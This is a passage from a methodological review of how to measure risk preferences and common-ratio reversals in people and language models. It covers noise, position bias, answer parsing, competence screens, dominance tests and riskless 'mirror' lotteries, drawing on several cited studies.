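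Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend continuing to use choices but counting a reversal only when the majority changes sides. In the noise example, the majority chooses the $3,000 option both times (88.1% and 62.2%), so the change does not count as a violation. Kahneman and Tversky's result still counts as a reversal under this stricter test, because the share taking the $3,000 option fell from 80% to 35%. In a collection of 143 studies, 41% show the common-ratio effect by this standard and 7% show the opposite. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, both figures are 10%.

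Majorities can still mislead when they combine answers from different people. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the $3,000 option in both choices, but find the second choice so close that they answer it at random. If the other third always take the $4,000 option, the share taking $3,000 falls from two thirds in the first choice to one third in the second, although nobody's preference has reversed. Repeating one prompt with one model largely avoids this problem.

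Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, also repeated the choices. They gave 115 students the same 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times each and timed their answers. They infer that a student prefers one lottery if, at every possible cut-off time, the student had chosen it more often than the other in the answers given by then. This inference holds under a wide range of assumptions about noise. The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and common-ratio reversals were still frequent. Noise can therefore exaggerate the effect in people, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Response times would be of little use for a model's one-token answers, which take about the same amount of computation whether the choice is easy or hard, but logits offer a more direct measure.

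### When errors look like risk aversion

Random errors can also distort measurements of risk aversion. Researchers often give people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, in which the riskier one gradually improves, and count how often they take the safer one. Suppose someone prefers the safer lottery in three of ten choices, but picks the lottery they don't prefer 10% of the time. On average, they will take the safer lottery 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4 times, and look slightly more risk-averse than they are. If they prefer the safer lottery in seven of the ten choices, the same error rate lowers the average count to 6.6, and they look slightly less risk-averse than they are.

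Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, used this effect to question earlier findings that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk-averse. They gave a large sample of Danes both types of list. Participants with lower ability appeared more risk-averse on one list and less on the other, as would happen if they made more errors. The link between ability and risk aversion disappeared in a statistical model that let the amount of noise vary with ability.

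Random errors can distort comparisons between large and small language models in the same way. If small models make more of these errors, they will look more risk-averse than large models on a list where most models switch early, and less risk-averse on a list where most switch late. Using both lists would reveal the problem.

### Identical options

Offering a model the same option twice can reveal a bias towards a position. Buchanan and Foster did this with 12 models that answered without reasoning. The options were investments, described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the models had to complete "I choose Option" with a letter. In one set of prompts, A and B were the same investment.

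An unbiased model should split its probability evenly between the answer letters. The evenness score in the table is 1 for an even split and 0 if one letter gets all the probability. For the other columns, seven open models saw pairs of different investments in both orders. These columns give the share of pairs in which the model picked the same position both times, so that position rather than content decided the choice. In a trade-off pair, the investment with the higher return is also riskier. In a near-equal pair, both investments have about the same utility under a fitted utility function.

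| Model | Evenness, identical options | Position decides, trade-offs | Position decides, near-equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.001 | 16.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 9.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 14.4% | 37.8% |

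When the options were identical, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B gave nearly all the probability to one letter, as did several commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.000) and GPT-4o (0.009). This is not a mistake in itself, because both letters lead to the same investment.

Position did not have this effect when one investment *dominated* the other, with a higher return and less risk. All 12 models favoured the better investment after the researchers corrected for position, and the seven open models chose it in both orders in all 1,260 comparisons. Researchers could consider excluding a model that failed such an easy test.

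In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, position decided 14% of trade-offs and 42% of near-equal pairs across the seven models. These figures contradict their claim in the main text that position bias has no economic consequences because it appears only when the investments are exactly the same. Position bias matters for the common-ratio pattern because researchers have to look for that pattern close to indifference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect-theory chooser on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 10.5% produced the reversal, and in all of those the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value.

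The identical-options test is also a poor guide to how much position matters in other choices. Gemma 4 has the lowest evenness score in the table, yet position decided fewer trade-offs for it than for any other model. Its logits respond to differences between investments almost 40 times as strongly as those of Llama 3.1 8B, so content can outweigh position. Its bias was also much weaker in ordinary pairs than in identical ones. In ordinary pairs, position shifted the logit gap by 0.57 on average, which would split a tie only 64 to 36. Gemma 4 may treat identical options as a special case, although larger biases in opposite directions could also be cancelling out in the average.

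### Swapping order and labels

A constant position bias can produce a common-ratio reversal even by the majority standard. Suppose the prompt always lists the $4,000 option first, and this adds 1 noise unit to that option's score. The square-root chooser's preference for the $3,000 option falls from 2 units to 1 in the first choice, and from 0.5 to −0.5 in the second. The chooser then takes the sure $3,000 73.1% of the time and the 25% chance of $3,000 37.8% of the time.

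Listing the $3,000 option first reverses the bias, giving gaps of 3 and 1.5. Averaging the two orders restores the true gaps of 2 and 0.5. Buchanan and Foster corrected the open models' logits in this way. For a model whose logits are hidden, researchers have to average the choice shares instead. In the second choice, 37.8% and 81.8% average to 59.8%, which is slightly below the correct 62.2% but still correctly above 50%.

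Averaging the two orders can also make a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between everything, because it scores exactly 50% on every pair. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) pooled both orders when it tested whether ten Llama models had *transitive* preferences, meaning that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 of 600 tests. But a model that always chose the first gamble would also have shown no violation, because choosing each gamble half the time satisfies both of the paper's definitions of transitivity. Reporting the two orders separately would distinguish such a model from a consistent one.

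Swapping the options may also fail to show whether a model favours a position or a letter. In Buchanan and Foster's prompts, option A always came first, even after they swapped the investments. They report that randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more. To separate the two effects fully, researchers need four versions of each question, with each lottery in both positions and under both labels.

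Buchanan and Foster found that written reasoning before the answer increased position bias in four small models, though in Qwen3-8B the bias also changed direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14.4 points with it. The study didn't test larger reasoning models, which may behave differently.

### What repetition and error models can repair

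Repeating a question reduces random error in the measured share of answers. With n independent answers, the standard error of a share p is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the 62.2% in the noise example, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points after 50 answers and 3.4 after 200, so it takes a few hundred answers to be confident that the share is above half.

With unlimited repetition, the two shares would converge to the chooser's true probabilities, 88.1% and 62.2%, so they would still differ. Repetition does allow a better comparison. Both shares are above half, and their log-odds are 2 and 0.5, the four-to-one ratio that expected utility predicts if noise is constant.

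Repeating a question does not remove a systematic bias, and the extra data can make the biased result look more convincing. When Buchanan and Foster described the same investments in a more compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. Repeating either prompt would give a more precise estimate for that prompt, but it would not show that the estimate depends on the layout.

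Valuations can be biased in the same way. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked directly how much a price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between two offers. If a model values two flights at $400 and $300, the customer should be indifferent when the second is $100 cheaper. The answers disagreed persistently, and no single set of dollar values could account for them. Averaging over repeated calls reduced the random scatter but not this disagreement. Replacing choices with valuations could therefore remove one source of inconsistency but introduce another.

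Statistical models can estimate errors and preferences together. Buchanan and Foster's model assigns each investment the value V = μ − βR, where μ is its expected return, R is the average squared return and β measures risk aversion. They estimate β separately from κ, which determines how consistently the language model picks the option it values more. Other error models add a small, fixed chance of a completely random answer.

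To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, then recovered estimates of 0.00009 and 0.00456 from new questions. This shows that the method works when a model's choices follow the formula. It can't show that an untrained model's choices do, because the training rewarded that behaviour. Using an error model with the wrong kind of noise could still make noise look like preference, so it helps to check whether the conclusion holds under both constant and proportional noise.

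### Forced answers and parsing rules

Requiring the model to answer with a single letter makes its answers easy to record, but gives it no room to calculate and no way to say that it is indifferent. If it is close to indifferent, the position of the options may decide its answer, and two answers decided this way can look like a reversal of preference. Buchanan and Foster defend the restriction as a way to measure the preference a model has before it deliberates. Such answers are weaker evidence about what the model would choose after working through the numbers.

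Longer answers can be hard to record correctly. Song and colleagues switched to one-token answers because some base models, which have no training as chatbots, rambled. In one response, Llama-3-8B wrote that it chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither. A parser that records the first gamble mentioned would treat this as a clear choice of Gamble 1, while one that records the last could produce a different result.

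Even one-token answers need interpreting. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B. Some of this may be formatting, since models often put an asterisk before a letter to make it bold. A vocabulary can also contain several versions of one letter, such as upper case, lower case and one with a space before it. Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all the versions. Counting only one could understate an option's probability, but including the lower-case "a" could count the start of an ordinary phrase as a choice of A.

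Atta-Duncan's parser rejected thousands of correct answers to word problems, and similar losses can make a model appear to reverse its preference. Suppose a model takes the $3,000 option in 45 of 100 answers to each of two choices. In the first choice, it tends to add an explanation when it takes the gamble, and the parser discards 18 of those 55 answers as unreadable. The sure $3,000 then makes up 45 of the 82 recorded answers, or 55%. If the parser reads every answer to the second choice, the majority appears to switch from the sure $3,000 to the 20% chance of $4,000. Reporting how many answers were discarded for each choice, and reading a sample by hand, would reveal the error.

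## Comprehension checks and competence screens

If a model can't read a 20% chance, or can't multiply it by a prize, its choices between gambles reveal little about its attitude to risk. Some researchers therefore test each model first and interpret its choices only if it passes. This *competence screen* excludes the models most likely to make such errors, but it doesn't correct any errors, and how well it excludes those models depends on the questions used.

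### A single switching point

*LLM economicus?*, the 2024 study that fitted probability weighting curves to two OpenAI models, began with nine models. Each was given a gamble and a list of seven sure amounts, and had to accept or reject every amount. An answer was valid if it had a single switching point, meaning that the model rejected every amount below some level and accepted every amount above it. The study required more than 80% of a model's answers to be valid, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models failed, so the study did not analyse their attitudes to risk.

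This test catches most random answers but can't catch a misread probability. Only eight of the 128 ways to accept or reject seven amounts are valid, so a model that answered at random would pass about 6% of the time. Suppose the gamble is an 80% chance of $4,000. A risk-neutral model would pass whether it read the chance correctly and switched at $3,200, read it as 70% and switched at $2,800, or ignored the percentage, assumed even odds and switched at $2,000.

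The test didn't require any multiplication, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. Both models had straight weighting curves for gains, but a model could get such a curve by comparing each sure amount with the stated value. Because that value was given, arithmetic errors are also a poor explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's bent curve for losses. Inconsistency is a better explanation, since the researchers found that the model was less stable on losses and sometimes acted against its stated strategy. They acknowledge that a model may pass their tests without understanding the game.

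### A screen for 54 models

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used a much broader screen, testing 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. To count as competent, a model had to answer at least 95% of the risk questions correctly in *STEER*, the exam by Raman and colleagues. It also had to be reliable, which mostly meant giving similar answers when a question was repeated.

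| Test | Measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Competency | Accuracy on *STEER*'s risk questions | At least 0.95 |
| Reliability on surveys | Standard deviation of repeated answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 | At most 0.12 |
| Reliability on lotteries | Distance from the closest pattern with one sharp switch | At most 0.12 |
| Reliability on lotteries | Distance from the closest pattern that moves in only one direction | At most 0.04 |
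| Reliability of advice | Share of repeated answers that a judge model found equally risky | At least 0.40 |

Fish and colleagues call these cut-offs lenient, but only 29 of the 54 models met them all. The screen removed 12 of the 15 models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but none of the three from xAI. All of Google's small Flash-Lite models failed, and so did some more capable models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 5.

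The lottery tests have the same weakness as the single switching point, because a model can misread 80% as 70% every time and still answer consistently. *STEER* partly addresses this by including calculation questions, which a model that misreads probabilities should get wrong.

*STEER*'s questions on "independence" test whether adding a third option changes a choice between two others, so they don't test the independence axiom that the common-ratio pattern violates. Other questions in the exam do, such as a choice between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45, followed by the same choice with both probabilities divided by four. Fish and colleagues left those out of the screen. A researcher studying the common-ratio pattern should do the same, because those questions would exclude models that have a real preference for certainty.

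### Lottery scores and advice

Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's score on lotteries predicts how risky its advice is. They also gave the models two surveys about risk, covering activities such as skydiving, and hundreds of human-written dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. The models wrote advice on each dilemma, and a judge model compared how risky the answers were. In a separate task, the models rated their preference between two pieces of advice, one from a risk-tolerant model and one from a cautious model.

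Models with more risk-tolerant survey answers gave riskier advice and preferred to receive it, but lottery scores predicted neither. In the rating task, one survey explained 28% of the variation between models, while a set of small lotteries explained 5%, which could easily be chance. The pattern was similar but weaker among 254 human participants, where the survey explained 2% of the variation in which advice they preferred and the lotteries explained almost none.

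The small lotteries, which offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10, could hardly have predicted anything, because 14 of the 29 models got exactly the score of a risk-neutral chooser that takes the sure sum in a tie. Larger lotteries, with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, separated the models better. Average certainty equivalents ranged from 5% to 51% below expected value, but these scores didn't predict advice either. For example, Claude Opus 5 was the fourth most risk-tolerant of the 29 models on the survey, but it recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100,000.

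Even after a model passes a screen, its lottery score is evidence only about how it chooses between lotteries of that kind. A model that is risk-averse on lotteries may not give cautious career advice. Such a difference between domains isn't a sign of number errors, since a person can consistently be cautious with money and keen on skydiving.

However, the sample was small and many of the models came from the same few families, so a weak link between lottery choices and advice could have gone unnoticed. The link between survey scores and advice is also modest. Each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale was associated with recommending the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often, and the 29 models' scores spanned only 1.3 points.

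### Which questions to ask, and when

A screen that uses different numbers from the main experiment, as in *STEER*, tests a general skill without revealing anything about the later choices. But a model with good general arithmetic may still misread a particular format or number. Reusing the main experiment's numbers can catch such errors, though it may also encourage the model to calculate when it later chooses.

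Check questions asked in a separate conversation don't affect the model's choice but, like a separate calculation, can't show what the model did when it chose. Questions asked after the choice in the same conversation don't affect it either, but the model may adjust its answers to justify what it picked.

The pass mark can apply to a whole model, a type of question or a single trial. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) used all three in a language experiment. It excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo for low overall accuracy, then dropped the sentence types that each remaining model understood less than 80% of the time. It also dropped individual trials in which the model got an accompanying sum wrong. Excluding question types or trials keeps more of the data than excluding whole models, and it catches a model that is accurate overall but fails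 on, say, every question about odds. But researchers then end up comparing models on different questions.

A pass mark is also reliable only if the test has enough questions. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 39% chance of scoring at least 95% on a 20-question test, but only about a 1% chance on a 200-question test.

### Dominance tests

The most useful questions for a screen are choices that don't depend on taste. One lottery *dominates* another if it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. For example, an 80% chance of $4,000 dominates a 75% chance of $4,000. Anyone who prefers more money should take the 80% chance, whether they are cautious, fond of long shots or inclined to give small probabilities extra weight. A model that misreads 80% as 70% will choose the other lottery. Unlike a request to restate the probability,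 this question requires the model to use it in a choice.

This definition is stricter than the one Buchanan and Foster used for investments, where the dominant option had a higher expected return and less risk. A sure $3,000 beats a 1% chance of $200,000 on both counts, but someone who likes long shots could still reasonably prefer the gamble.

Even the choice of a strictly dominated lottery can reflect taste rather than error when the same random draw decides both lotteries. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number from 1 to 100 determines the payoffs.

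| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but A has a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A dominates B. But if the number drawn is above 80, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly choose B. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42% of 90 participants chose the dominated lottery. A screen should therefore avoid lotteries that share a draw.

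Like ranking tests, dominance tests can't detect a distortion that keeps probabilities in the right order, such as the compression rule. This is an advantage if the distortion is a real preference, because the screen shouldn't exclude preferences, but a drawback if it is a misreading.

### Does screening favour risk-neutral models?

A screen can change the apparent risk attitude of a group of models without changing any model's choices. Suppose 50 of 100 models are risk-neutral, calculating expected value and following it, while the other 50 are cautious and calculate less well. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second pass, 45 of the 60 remaining models are risk-neutral, so the risk-neutral share rises from 50% to 75%. The higher figure is suitable for a claim about competent models but would be misleading as a description of models in general.

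The problem is worse if the screen marks risk aversion as an error. One sample question in *STEER* asks which job to choose "to maximize your expected salary", so a risk-averse model can answer correctly by following the instruction. Another offers a guaranteed $10,000 or a 50% chance of $25,000 and asks which to choose, without saying what to maximize. A chooser with square-root utility should take the guaranteed $10,000, but an answer key that assumes risk neutrality would mark this wrong. With a pass mark of 95%, a few such questions could exclude a competent but risk-averse model.

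Reliability tests may favour risk-neutral models too. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that newer models are more stable because they are more likely to maximise expected value. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 was extremely risk-averse and often refused to answer, so a screen that requires valid answers could remove one of the most cautious models.

Screening doesn't remove all cautious models. In Fish and colleagues' results, all 29 models that passed valued the larger lotteries below expected value on average. The published lottery scores don't cover the models that failed, so it is unclear whether those models were more cautious. Reporting results with and without the screen would answer this. Experiments on people raise the same question, and economists disagree about whether to drop participants who fail comprehension questions about riskless copies of lotteries.

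### When a check changes the choice, or has no bearing on it

A check before the choice may prompt a calculation the model wouldn't otherwise have made. *LLM economicus?* faced this problem in another experiment, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. The competence test required models to write down, as part of their answer, what each player would receive. The researchers doubted that this affected behaviour much, because only GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its strategy significantly when they varied the answer format.

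Gambles may be more sensitive, because older OpenAI models moved closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning. Researchers can measure the effect by giving the check before the choice in half of the trials and after it in the other half. If the model takes the 80% gamble more often when the check comes first, the check has probably influenced the choice.

Conversely, a model may pass the check but not use the same information when it chooses, as happened with expected values in many of the older models studied by Mikaelson and colleagues. Researchers can test whether a model uses a probability by changing it and keeping everything else the same. If a model chooses the gamble over the sure $3,000 equally often at 80% and at 60%, its correct answer to a question about the 80% is weak evidence that the probability affects its choice. This test works best near the point of indifference,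 because a very cautious model could have good reason to refuse both gambles.

### Letting the chooser revise

Researchers can point out a conflict between a chooser's choices and let it reconsider, instead of testing its understanding beforehand. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first decided whether they wanted rules such as independence to make choices for them, then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person changes the choices to fit the rule.

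Participants did so in 47% of conflicts across six rules, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence. To test whether people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers L to M should choose M once each is mixed with the same third lottery. Few people selected these rules, but those who did and then broke them got the same chance to revise. An online follow-up with 500 people focused on independence. The rows below add up to less than 100% because some people made other changes.

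| Rule in conflict with the choices | Left the conflict | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite rule, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite rule, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the laboratory, people revised their choices to follow independence somewhat more often than to follow its opposite, though the figure for the opposite rule comes from only 29 conflicts. Online, they did both equally often. Because the opposite rule was designed to be unappealing, the online revisions are weak evidence that people regarded their violations of independence as mistakes.

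Herweg and colleagues worried that the absurd opposite rules made the standard ones look better by comparison, so they removed the opposite rules. They also let people revisit all their choices, rather than only the conflicting ones. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. They didn't test independence, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result for that rule. They also chose lotteries in which avoiding regret gave people a reason to break the rules.

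No published study appears to have tried this procedure on language models. A researcher could show a model that it took the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, explain why these choices violate expected utility, and invite it to change either answer or neither. If the model had misread 80% as 70%, it might correct the error and switch to the 80% gamble. But because chatbots are trained to be helpful, it might also change an answer because it treats the explanation as a hint that it was wrong or a request to be consistent. It may also reproduce the textbook answer to the common-ratio problem from its training data.

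Fish and colleagues offer limited evidence on compliance. They did not detect a tendency for models to give riskier advice to people who were more willing to take risks. However, those models had to infer what the person wanted from a written dilemma, which is a much subtler cue than being told that two answers conflict.

The opposite rules would be a useful control for models too. If a model changes its choices as readily to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence, it is probably complying. Researchers should also repeat both questions without mentioning any conflict, because random answering can look like reconsideration. The noisy square-root chooser from the previous section shows the common-ratio pattern in a third of its pairs. If it answers both questions again from scratch, its new choices will be consistent 59% of the time.

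## Riskless copies of lotteries

A model can pass a comprehension check on the numbers and then not use them when it chooses. Researchers can instead test reading and arithmetic within the choice itself by offering a riskless copy of a lottery, which has the same prizes in the same proportions but pays the average for certain. One option is then better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

### One box or all of them

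Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, calls such a copy a *deterministic mirror*. Participants read about 100 boxes of money. In a version of the main example, 80 boxes would contain $4,000 each and 20 would be empty. In the lottery, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out its contents, so the chance of $4,000 is 80%. In the mirror, the experimenter opens every box, adds up the contents and divides by 100:

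(80 × $4,000 + 20 × $0) / 100 = $3,200.

The chooser gets exactly $3,200, the lottery's expected value. The table shows how four choosers would respond if they could take $3,000 instead.

| Chooser | Lottery or $3,000 | Mirror or $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, reads correctly | Lottery | Mirror |
| Square-root utility, reads correctly | $3,000 | Mirror |
| Risk-neutral, reads 80 boxes as 70 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
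| Square-root utility, thinks the mirror is a lottery | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The cautious chooser and the one that misreads the number of boxes make the same choice when offered the lottery, but different choices when offered the mirror. The mirror pays $3,200, so anyone who prefers more money should take it over $3,000, but the misreader thinks it pays only $2,800 and takes the $3,000. The chooser in the last row reads every number correctly and has an ordinary dislike of risk, but believes that a single box decides the mirror's payment. Much of the argument about mirrors is over how many participants share this belief.

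Mirrors could also separate how a chooser reads a probability, r, from how it weights that probability, w. As the first section explained, choices between lotteries reveal only the combined effect, c(p) = w(r(p)). If weighting applies only to chances, a chooser should value a mirror with a single prize x at r(p) × x, whatever the shape of its utility function, because the choice is between two sure sums. The researcher could then estimate r from the mirror and, after allowing for utility, w from the lottery.

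### The fourfold pattern

Oprea used mirrors to study the *fourfold pattern*, a well-known set of findings about how people value simple gambles. People tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The compression rule from the first section produces all four tendencies if money counts at face value. It turns 10% into 18.5% and 90% into 76.1%, which gives these valuations for a $25 prize or loss:

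| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $25 | $4.63, above the expected $2.50 (seeks risk) | $19.02, below the expected $22.50 (avoids risk) |
| Lose $25 | −$4.63, below the expected −$2.50 (avoids risk) | −$19.02, above the expected −$22.50 (seeks risk) |

In the main version of the experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, in random order. For all but two of each kind, they worked down a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps and marked where they would switch to the sure amount. The fourfold pattern appeared in the lotteries, as expected, but also in the mirrors, about as strongly.

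People also showed *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, in the mirrors. The two remaining tasks tested this by offering a choice between a sure $0 and an even mix of a fixed loss and a gain that rose in $2 steps down the list. People were reluctant to accept the mix even when the gain was larger than the loss and the mirror was therefore certain to pay a positive sum. Those who departed further from expected value in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries. Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that they reveal little about people's taste for risk.

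### Confused participants and random answers

In early 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the result to participants' confusion. Simonsohn summarised their case on the research blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants answered questions about an option with 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 empty ones. The lottery version pays $16 with a 50% chance, while the mirror version always pays $8. Across the lottery and mirror questions, 75% of participants made at least one mistake. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of the mirrors was the expected value, but the lotteries still showed the fourfold pattern.

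About 21% of participants valued a clearly worse option above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. Earlier experiments by other researchers found a rate of about 3%. Even among participants who had made no mistakes on the questions, the rate was 12.4%.

Simonsohn points out that random answers alone can create the fourfold pattern. Suppose 80% of participants value everything correctly and 20% pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average value for the 10% mirror is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. For the 90% mirror, it is $20.50. These averages are close to those the compression rule gives, although nobody in the group compresses probabilities. The medians are still correct, at $2.50 and $22.50.

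Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the median hides the remaining errors. Even among people who made no mistakes on the questions, average valuations of the mirrors showed the pattern in every task. About three quarters of the valuations that differed from expected value did so in the direction prospect theory predicts.

The imbalance Oprea found is not good evidence of a systematic distortion, because random answers could produce one at least as large. An amount picked at random between $0 and $25 has a 90% chance of being above $2.50 and a 75% chance of being above $6.25, the value of the 25% mirror.

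Oprea also denies that most participants were confused when they began the valuations. The questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each mistake before continuing. Mistakes on the mirror questions fell by more than half over the series, and only 10% of participants gave lottery-style answers to every question that could reveal the confusion. People who made more mistakes in training also showed more of the fourfold pattern in lotteries, where they could hardly have been wrong about whether there was risk. Oprea attributes both the mistakes and the pattern to low effort, which he sees as a typical response to a complex task.

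If so, both sides agree that careless answers distort valuations, but Simonsohn believes that such answers were much rarer in the earlier experiments that support prospect theory. Carelessness could also explain why people's errors in mirrors and lotteries are correlated, because, as Wu (2025) notes in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, people who give noisy answers would show the pattern in both tasks.

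One remedy is to replace the list of amounts with a single choice, such as $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. Random answers then pull the results towards an even split at every probability, so they can't create a switch from seeking risk to avoiding it. Simonsohn reports that in an experiment of this kind by Wu, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they faced lotteries, but not when they faced mirrors.

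### From errors without risk to choices under risk

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that mirrors can produce the fourfold pattern but rejects Oprea's inference from it. Kahneman and Tversky never thought that probability weighting was rational or that it occurred only under risk. They based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature. If people are insensitive to proportions of every kind, they will give "80 of 100 boxes" too little weight whether one box determines the payment or all of them do. Errors in mirrors would then support prospect theory as a description of how people choose between lotteries.

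Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, while Wakker uses it for whatever people's choices reveal, including their mistakes. In the reply to Banki and colleagues, Oprea also presents the result as support for an old interpretation of prospect theory as a description of mental shortcuts.

But if Wakker is right that the weighting function w applies to any proportion, a mirror reveals w(r(p)), just as a lottery does, so it can't separate misreading from weighting. Distorted valuations of mirrors would still show that the distortion doesn't depend on risk.

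A chooser may also be sensitive to complexity without making a mistake. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) describes a chooser that values a lottery at its expected utility minus a cost, which depends on how the probability is divided among the prizes but not on what the prizes are. This chooser dislikes complicated gambles, and in some versions of the theory it can show the common-ratio pattern. Sure sums have no such cost, so it would value mirrors correctly. Mirrors can therefore reveal errors caused by complexity, but not a dislike of complicated gambles.

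### Three methods that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared riskless copies with two other ways of detecting bad choices in seven experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. Many choices were between a sure sum and a 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the lottery's expected value in about half of these choices and $1 below it in the rest, so a risk-neutral chooser would take it about half the time. Other choices multiplied both winning probabilities by 0.2 to test for the common-ratio pattern.

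The riskless versions also used bags of tickets, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. Participants had to work out that amount from a formula, such as 0.8 × $30.

When there was real risk, people took the sure sum about three quarters of the time. They chose the safer option 15 to 17 percentage points less often when both probabilities were multiplied by 0.2, which is the common-ratio effect. The three methods led to different conclusions about whether this effect was an error.

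| Method | Size of the common-ratio effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to fill in each option's chances and prizes | 15 points if correct, 8 if not | The effect is not an error |
| Ask how confident people are, from 0 to 100 | 19 points at 50 or above, −15 below 50 | The lack of an effect is an error |
| Look for the same effect in riskless copies | 17 points with risk, 14 without | The effect is an error |

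Checking people's understanding was informative but missed some errors. In the riskless choices, where the researchers knew the right answer, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in every chance and prize correctly. These people tended to avoid an option that required a calculation when the other didn't, so some of them may not have trusted their own sums.

Confidence was hard to interpret. When Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 other people why they were less than fully confident about a risky choice, the most common main reason was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Someone can give this reason and still be sure they chose well.

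Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where this was the main reason, people said the uncertain payment made it hard to know which option was best for them. Low confidence may therefore reflect real difficulty. Enke and Graeber also point out that nobody has established whether the common-ratio effect is a mistake, so its relationship with confidence can't show whether confidence detects mistakes well.

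### Why lotteries and riskless copies looked alike

Bernheim and colleagues list six reasons why people might show the same pattern with and without risk. Three imply that the risky choices are faulty, and the data support none of those three.

| Explanation | Are the risky choices faulty? | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| People think the riskless task involves risk | No | Yes |
| People misunderstand both tasks in the same way | Yes | No |
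| People take the same shortcuts in both tasks | Yes | No |
| People avoid the sum by treating the riskless task as a lottery | No | Possibly |
| People make the same calculation errors in both tasks | Yes | No |
| People doubt their own sums and play safe | No | Possibly |

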